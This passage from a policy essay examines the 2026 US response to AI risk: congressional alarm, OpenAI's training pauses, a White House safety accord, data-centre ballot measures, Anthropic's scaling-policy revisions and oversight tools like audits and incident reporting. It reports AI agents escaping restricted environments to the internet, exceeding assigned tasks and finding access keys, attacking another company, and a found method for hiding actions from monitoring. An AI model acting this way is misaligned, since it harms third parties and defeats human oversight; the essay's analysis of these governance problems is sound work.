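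Three days later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), published by Axios, reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, pushed a bipartisan bill to make developers build in a kill switch. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce the bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

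"Panic" describes some of these members, but Solender found that the congressional leaders who controlled the agenda showed little urgency. The House had four more days in session before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about dealing with AI in 2027. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", but liked the idea of a select committee because it would spare the member's own staff from having to learn about AI. Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a kill-switch bill in a day, but a fellow Republican stopped him.

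### The second pause and the accord

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The press had also just learned that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites. On the Department of Education's site, the agents found developers' access keys, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*.

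During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired these before it resumed on 1 October. The exercise also revealed a dangerous bug in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. In a separate pilot review, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

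On 29 September, while training was still paused, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all this.

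The accord's text clearly reflects the events of the summer. The companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also accept that it may make sense to make these promises law as the technology develops. For now nobody can enforce them, although Trump called the accord "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

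The same day, Trump ordered the government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The elections

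On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and wants strong AI laws, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing.

Voters decided 41 local data-centre measures in ten states and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers, which define the measures differently, count up to 46. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data-centre development, even though one campaign group estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

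Concerns about electricity bills and noise largely decided these votes. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. In Ohio, where about half of the restrictions passed, Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University found the same worry about bills and the power grid in cities, suburbs and farming areas, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

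The anger also predated Coxon's posts by a year. Residential electricity prices rose about 10 percent nationally between January and August 2025, and about 20 percent that year in New Jersey, where growing demand from data centres was one cause (Los Angeles Times, *Promises of lower energy bills win big on election day*, 2025). In Georgia, voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates utilities after Georgia Power's bills rose six times in two years (AP, *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers*, 2025). Talk of extinction may have added to the anger in 2026, but the votes would probably have gone the same way without it.

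Some politicians treated AI and data centres as one subject. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* rightly adds that the backlash against data centres was more about bills and noise than about AI itself. A pollster who asks whether "AI and data centres" influenced someone's vote can't tell which of the two mattered.

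### Where things stood in December

By early December lawmakers were circulating several bills and drafts, some with bipartisan support. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Lawmakers had not agreed on which of these to combine, whether a federal law should override state laws, or whether to create a new Senate committee. Sanders called AI a national emergency. A new group, Irreplaceable, began a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.

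Votes are the main obstacle. Wiblin estimates that the Democrats will hold 56 of 100 seats in the next Senate and at least 250 of 435 in the House. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a delaying tactic. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks that ending a filibuster is probably possible for an AI bill, but that overriding a veto would be very hard at today's level of concern. An investor who spoke to NDTV (2026) did not expect sweeping federal laws before 2029.

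States have moved faster. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and resembles SB 53. Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits of frontier developers, which California had dropped.

### Incidents and predictions

The table sorts the main decisions by what came before them. Coming before a decision is not the same as causing it.

| Decision | What came before | Kind of evidence | Legal force |
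|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | The extinction statement | Prediction | None |
| Biden's order, 2023 | ChatGPT and warnings of several kinds | Present harms and predictions | Binding until January 2025 |
| SB 53, 2025 | The veto of SB 1047 and an expert review | Mostly prediction | Binding in California |
| OpenAI's first pause, 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and tests of Astra | Incident and test results | None |
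| OpenAI's second pause, 2026 | A model's escape to the internet | Incident | None |
| Push for kill-switch and superintelligence bills, 2026 | Coxon's posts | Prediction | Not passed |
| White House accord, 2026 | The incidents and Coxon's posts | Both | None |
| Limits on data centres, 2026 | Rising bills and noise | Local harm | Binding locally |

In 2026 OpenAI changed its practices after incidents, while members of Congress rushed to make proposals after a prediction. The responses may have differed partly because an incident shows what needs fixing. OpenAI knew which barrier its agents had got through and which training runs nobody had been monitoring. Coxon gave members of Congress a date by which everyone might be dead, but they had to devise remedies themselves and proposed half a dozen different ones.

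The table makes the split look cleaner than it is. Congress normally takes most of August off, so members alarmed by the July attack had little chance to act on it before Coxon resigned. Coxon cited Hugging Face as a warning shot, and people may have believed his forecast because they had just read about the agents. Wiblin says the hacks and the resignation together did the most to build support in Congress. He may be right, but they came eight weeks apart and nobody has measured their effects separately.

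### Judging OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI does fairly well on the process test. It responded to actual events, stopped the work that seemed most dangerous and continued the rest. It reviewed workloads one at a time before restarting them, and in September it tested its own repairs by attacking them.

But OpenAI acted late, since a company testing how well its models hack had good reason to monitor all of those tests beforehand. Its first repairs were also incomplete, as another model reached the internet 33 days after OpenAI announced them. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

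It is too early to judge the results, though the downsides look small. At the growth rate in the earlier example of overhang, two weeks add about 9 percent to effective computation, so neither pause could have caused much of a jump. The discovery of the Brotli bug is a clear benefit because it has led to a fix for software that many other companies use. Nobody can say whether the pauses prevented a worse attack.

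They also provide little evidence of whether companies would accept the kind of pause campaigners want. OpenAI stopped for days to repair its security and always intended to resume.

### Judging the accord and the Illinois law

The accord and the Illinois law are both based on the idea that someone outside a company should check its work. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI is a good argument for this. They found a way for agents to escape monitoring in OpenAI's systems, even though the company had strong reasons to look for one itself.

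The accord improves on earlier promises because it also covers training. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, promised President Biden that they would test their systems for dangers before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test before release, so a company could have kept that promise and still had the accident.

The accord's process was still poor. The signers finished it three weeks after Coxon's posts. They chose no common auditor or method, so each company can pick its own evaluator, which reports to a committee of the company's own board. A company that does nothing faces no penalty. The accord would pass the result test if all six companies kept their promises, since even a sceptic about extinction can want them to stop their models from hacking strangers. Currently, the public has no good way to find out whether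 the companies are keeping them.

Illinois makes a similar check mandatory. This decision is sounder in design, because audits produce the evidence legislators need to tighten or drop a rule, and they are useful at almost any probability of catastrophe. It could still fail if the auditors depend on the companies for income, or if too few people are qualified to do the work. The OpenAI review also suggests that after a flaw is found, someone has to go back and check the repair. Nobody can judge the law by its results yet, and Congress may override it before anyone can.

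### Judging the votes on data centres

Voters who limited data centres were mostly judging things they could observe, such as their electricity bills and the noise of cooling fans, rather than forecasts. Many of the measures are also moderate. The National Law Review found that several apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days, after which they come up for review.

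Other measures are harder to defend. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Electricity bills have also risen for other reasons, such as the cost of modernising the grid and protecting it against storms and wildfires, and a town that turns away a data centre still pays those costs. Making data centres pay for the power lines and power plants they need might have helped residents more, but a yes-or-no ballot measure made it hard to compare the two options.

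Local bans on data centres have had small effects so far. More than 300 bans had delayed three projects totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while developers expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. The bans also benefit owners of existing data centres, who face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

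The caps do very little to protect against dangerous AI. A 25-megawatt site can run about 18,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. At 40 percent of their top speed, those chips could repeat GPT-4's training run in about a month. OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. The voters mostly wanted lower bills, and the caps' weakness as a safeguard is another reason not to count their votes as support for a pause.

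### Panic or inaction

Critics of alarm can point to the autumn of 2026 as an example of the hasty policymaking they expected. A senator tried to regulate an industry in a day, and a representative wanted a special session on a subject Congress had no plan for. The president responded to warnings about superintelligence by renaming the technology after it. September was not a month of calm deliberation, although some proposals were older or more careful than the mood around them.

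None of the hurried bills became law, however. The alarm of 2023 led to one federal order, which lasted less than 15 months, and the alarm of 2026 had produced no binding federal law by 4 December. The restrictions that took effect that autumn were local and mainly about electricity, noise and land. The absence of any harsh law so far suggests that fear of extinction does not reliably lead to one.

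The critics' best reply is that the hastily written bills failed because of who happened to hold power. Republican leaders didn't want to act and had little time to do so. But this blocked bills regardless of quality, including incident reporting and whistleblower rules. The obstacle to hasty bills also weakens in January, when the Democrats take over.

Wiblin, who wants Congress to do far more, thinks voters may want politicians to lash out at AI companies after a severe enough incident. He also expects that most of the legislators writing the rules then will know much less about AI than those working on them now. The critics have a similar fear. Wiblin proposes drafting good laws before such an incident, which the critics could also support.

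## Is public alarm needed to hold developers in check?

Two waves of alarm have led to few binding rules, but defenders of alarm can reply that there would have been even fewer without it. Their argument has four premises: some of the harm developers risk would fall on others, developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't, their voluntary restraint weakens under competition, and legislatures neglect problems that voters don't notice. If all four are true, a careless developer has little reason to slow down unless the public demands it.

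### Who pays for a disaster

Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1.3 billion. A $3 billion precaution that removes the danger would be well worth it for society but would leave the company $1.7 billion worse off. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. The company's value in this example is close to Anthropic's, which had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

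Developers have a reason to guard against extinction, because they would die too. But each developer's life is only one of the eight billion that would be lost, and each stands to keep a much larger share of the profits. Some also believe that a rival would build the same system anyway, in which case holding back wouldn't save them.

Companies don't collect the full benefits of their work either. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI is similar, a company that cares only about profit may develop useful products too slowly as well as too carelessly. So the first premise is a good argument for making developers take more care, but a weaker one for making them stop.

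### What outsiders can't see

Wiblin wants Congress to ask AI companies under oath, among other things, which models they are training now, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. Nobody outside the companies can answer these questions reliably. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats who will lead congressional committees have promised to investigate AI companies, so some answers may come out without a new law.

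Developers are often unsure how dangerous their own models are. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Outsiders can also find things that a developer has missed, as METR and Redwood Research did when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring.

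The second premise is true, but alarm doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Coxon's posts, for instance, included no result that others could check. Frightened voters can demand that companies let inspectors in, but the inspectors still have to find out whether the fear is justified.

### A pledge to pause

The third premise has had an unusually clear test. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about dangers that its models did not yet pose. For example, if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, the company would have to adopt stricter safeguards. The policy covered catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic 2023).

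When Anthropic announced the policy, it said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety work fell behind. It told the British government the same in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. Later versions of the policy changed the conditions for a pause.

| Version | What Anthropic committed to |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause if safeguards fell behind, except in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor |
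| October 2024 | The same, but it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger level without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | To keep its existing safeguards, with no commitment to pause |
| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that it remained free to pause |

Anthropic had already weakened a smaller promise. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. When Claude Opus 4 needed the third level in May 2025, Anthropic had still not set out all the warning signs it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the 2024 revision.

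Another threshold in Anthropic's policy was more demanding. It required a detailed safety case once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February 2026, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the commitment to pause.

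Anthropic gave three main reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to make a strong case for action by other companies or governments. Politics had shifted towards growth and competitiveness, and the US government had done little about safety. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. RAND, a research organisation, has said that its highest security standard for protecting models against theft is "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also argued that stopping alone would let less responsible developers take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

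People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He accepted that people could easily have thought it was a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A LessWrong commenter on his essay replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some now consider any such commitment worthless.

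Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They think dropping the pledge openly was better than keeping it and using the exception, which would have given the company a reason to understate the danger. That seems right as advice to Anthropic, but the lesson for everyone else is that the company dropped its most expensive promise as the time to keep it approached.

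Competition can also spread good practice. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. thezvi objects that this works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which also encourages others to build superintelligence faster.

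Anthropic also showed some restraint after dropping the pledge. It delayed training its next model, and on 30 November it said it was holding back the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. No incident had prompted the training delay, according to a passage from Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

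Outsiders can't check the delay. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already mentioned it in its October share filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The newsletter's writer therefore believes something really was delayed.

The third premise therefore holds for restraint that could make a company fall behind its competitors, and less clearly for a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic dropped its pledge when few politicians were worried about AI, and delayed its training after the alarm in September. But the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's preparations to sell shares also came between those two decisions, so the timing is weak evidence that alarm caused the delay.

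### How problems reach lawmakers

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three mostly separate streams: problems, proposals that specialists have refined for years, and politics, which includes the public mood and changes of government. A new law becomes likely when someone brings the three together during a short "policy window". Kingdon also found that the president, members of Congress and other prominent people largely decide which problems get attention, while less visible specialists, such as academics and congressional staff, largely develop the possible solutions.

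In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are one way these windows open. He defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that harm or could harm a particular place or group, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, partly by analysing testimony to Congress. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress ended some 15 years of deadlock by passing the Oil Pollution Act. Hurricanes changed the agenda less than earthquakes did, even though they often did more damage. Birkland argues that this was because scientists and engineers had organised to push for earthquake policies, and no comparable group pushed for hurricane policies.

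Nobody knows how often focusing events lead to laws, because it is hard to list all the events that legislators ignored. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied one kind of event, mass shootings, in a 2020 paper on American gun policy. Legislators introduced 15 percent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. The effect on laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. The number of laws that loosened gun restrictions rose sharply under Republicans, while the researchers found no significant change in the laws passed under Democrats.

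Congress's response to AI in 2026 looks similar so far. After the Hugging Face attack, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 23 July 2026). By 10 September senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, and people familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The resignation was not a focusing event by Birkland's definition, since it harmed nobody, but it came soon after an attack that did cause harm. Kingdon thought a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself and more often reinforces a worry people already have.

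The best support for the fourth premise comes from research on what happens when voters aren't paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while the subject was obscure and technical, and had much less control once voters cared about it. California's SB 53 passed without widespread public alarm, but it left out the audits that companies had fought in SB 1047.

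Attention from voters isn't enough, though, and it can make agreement harder. Frances Lee found in 2008 that US senators divide more along party lines on issues the president has made his own, including some with little ideological content. Trump has now taken a strong position on AI, so the parties may divide over it despite voters' attention. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

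Lawmakers can also take an interest in AI without involving the public. In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine private forums on AI, with technology executives among the guests. Bills on election deepfakes, privacy and high-risk systems later failed. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, but *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that secrecy contributed, because the press and public learned little about the proposals or why they mattered.

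Together, the four premises make a good case that developers need outside pressure, but they don't show that it has to come from fear of extinction. A well-documented accident, an investigation or a large lawsuit could also provide it, though an accident does so only after someone has been hurt.

### If superintelligence is a fantasy

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues for intervention even though he does not believe the extinction warnings. He says nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, but that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. He considers the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack negligent, and compares them to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway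 in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

This argument holds whatever the probability of extinction, so it avoids the dispute over how to estimate that probability. It also fits the first premise, because the test harmed a company that had not agreed to it. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", which is still a reason to require safer testing. He stresses that slowing companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would not affect most other kinds of AI research.

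His confidence about superintelligence is harder to defend. A reader replied that the best models scored under 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. Such fast progress makes it risky to assume that superintelligence is many inventions away, although a benchmark can't show that it is possible.

Newport's explanation of the companies' behaviour may also be too narrow. He thinks their leaders' beliefs about superintelligence make them incapable of reform. If ordinary competition is the main cause, replacing the leaders with people who don't share those beliefs would change little, and binding rules would still be needed.

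Alarm did influence Newport, though not in the way the people who raised it intended. He writes that his "last straw" was hearing Anthropic employees say they might be risking billions of lives. He took this as evidence of how the companies think rather than of what their machines will do.

### When warnings wear out

Tech Trenches' writer says AI developers have been repeating since 2019 that their technology is dangerous, that it scares them, and that they want to be regulated. That year, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics worry that people who hear too many such warnings will ignore one that matters.

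Tornado warnings offer some evidence on whether false alarms weaken later warnings, because most tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people than otherwise expected where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Other researchers have found little or no effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed people in the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had done little to stop people leaving for the second.

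Defenders of public warnings can reply that a good warning system often has to raise false alarms. A mayor is right to evacuate a city for a one-in-five chance of a hurricane, for example, even though the hurricane will usually miss. But it is hard to persuade people to keep listening after false alarms.

Warnings seem to work better when they state the odds. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to use forecasts to decide whether to salt icy roads. Telling them the chance of freezing improved their decisions and their trust more than a modest cut in false alarms did. By that standard, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years, along with his statement that present models pose little risk, was a better warning than a headline saying AI will kill everyone. But people whose AI warnings have distant dates, or none, can't earn trust the way tornado forecasters can,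 because they won't soon learn whether they were right.

### Aiming at the wrong thing

Alarm can prompt legislators to act without directing them to the right problem. The public anger of 2026 produced limits on data centres that do little to make AI safer, and the thalidomide scandal helped pass a law that mostly dealt with whether drugs worked. The gun study suggests this is common, since the party in power may use the attention to pursue something it already wanted.

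Kingdon's work supports the reply that specialists can prepare proposals in advance. Ready-made proposals have an advantage when a policy window opens, because there is little time to write new ones. For this reason, Wiblin proposes drafting AI laws before the next shock, when he expects campaigners to rally around a slogan such as "ban superintelligence". A slogan that simple could help pass a law, but the law's drafters would still have to define superintelligence, which the Sanders and Casar bill does not do clearly.

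### Whether existing law is enough

Public alarm would be unnecessary if courts and regulators could already make AI developers careful. Companies that cause harm can face negligence lawsuits, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can punish deceptive or unfair conduct. Hugging Face, for example, would not need a new AI law to sue OpenAI for damages.

Shavell argued in 1984 that lawsuits work better than rules made in advance when companies know more about the danger than regulators do, because companies that expect to pay for accidents can choose the best precautions themselves. Rules work better when the harm could exceed what a company can pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue. AI developers do know more than regulators, which favours lawsuits for ordinary harms, but the harm from a catastrophe could exceed what developers can pay, which favours rules.

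Existing law also has gaps for moderate harms. The main American computer-crime law punishes intentional unauthorized access, so prosecutors would struggle to apply it to a company whose AI agents broke into a computer without anyone intending it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that one House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators wanted to go further by giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so it could have weakened some existing protections.

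### Letting alarm start the work

In Kingdon's account, the public and prominent politicians can insist that a problem needs attention and leave the remedy to specialists. Governments and companies have tried several ways to keep these two decisions separate.

Thresholds agreed in advance let people choose a response before a scare or a commercial race distorts their judgement. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions about weapons. But the company also decided whether its models had reached each threshold, and it could change the thresholds. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because reaching a threshold was so burdensome that the company had an incentive not to declare it. An outside body could take over that decision. Ambiguity about whether a model has reached a threshold is harder to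 remove, and the clearest triggers, such as an agent escaping from a test, may come too late.

Incident reporting shows how common each kind of failure is, so lawmakers don't have to judge by the most frightening case. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake but warned only its own company. Since 1976 NASA has collected more than two million confidential safety reports from pilots and others, who get some protection from penalties in return. Nobody can say how many crashes these reports have prevented.

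Hospitals have had less success. In 2012 US government inspectors estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients, partly because staff didn't realise they had to report them. California now requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but the state's first public summary isn't due until 2027.

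An employee who sees something dangerous may have no safe option except to resign and warn the world. Legal protection would let that person take the details to an official who can check them. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the main financial regulator. Of the employees who were named, 82 percent said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

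A bipartisan bill in Congress would protect current and former AI workers who report security weaknesses or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

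Evaluators can test both a company's claims and a critic's fears, provided they are really independent. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on auditor independence in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. Many auditors falsely reported that emissions were just within the legal limit. For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

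Under the White House accord, AI companies choose their own evaluators, as the ordinary Gujarat factories did. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. In April the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, the power to request further reviews and approve the reviewers. This is an improvement, although Anthropic still makes the initial choice of reviewer.

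Expiry dates guard against laws outlasting the fear that prompted them. When Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, it set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It then extended them briefly and made 14 permanent in 2006, so the deadline had little effect. Another deadline, in 2015, had more. Edward Snowden had by then revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that programme when it renewed the law. A review seems to work best when lawmakers have learned something new, so an expiry date on an AI law would do more good alongside incident reports and audits. But an expiry date could also let a useful safeguard lapse if a divided Congress failed to renew it.

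Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen people to hear evidence and make recommendations, which gives the public a say after it has had time to think. A similar panel of residents examined genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976. In Ireland, 64 percent of an assembly's members voted in 2017 for legal abortion without restriction as to reasons, and a year later 66 percent of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. The approach was less successful in France, where President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention unfiltered but then weakened or dropped many of them. In 2021 the members gave his government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

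In 2024 Belgium held a panel of 60 citizens on AI, which made recommendations for the European Union but had no power over any law. Citizens' assemblies are also slow. Ireland's spent about five months on abortion, longer than a frontier developer may now take to produce a new model. Assemblies are therefore better suited to lasting questions, such as how much danger the public will accept in return for new medicines, than to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.
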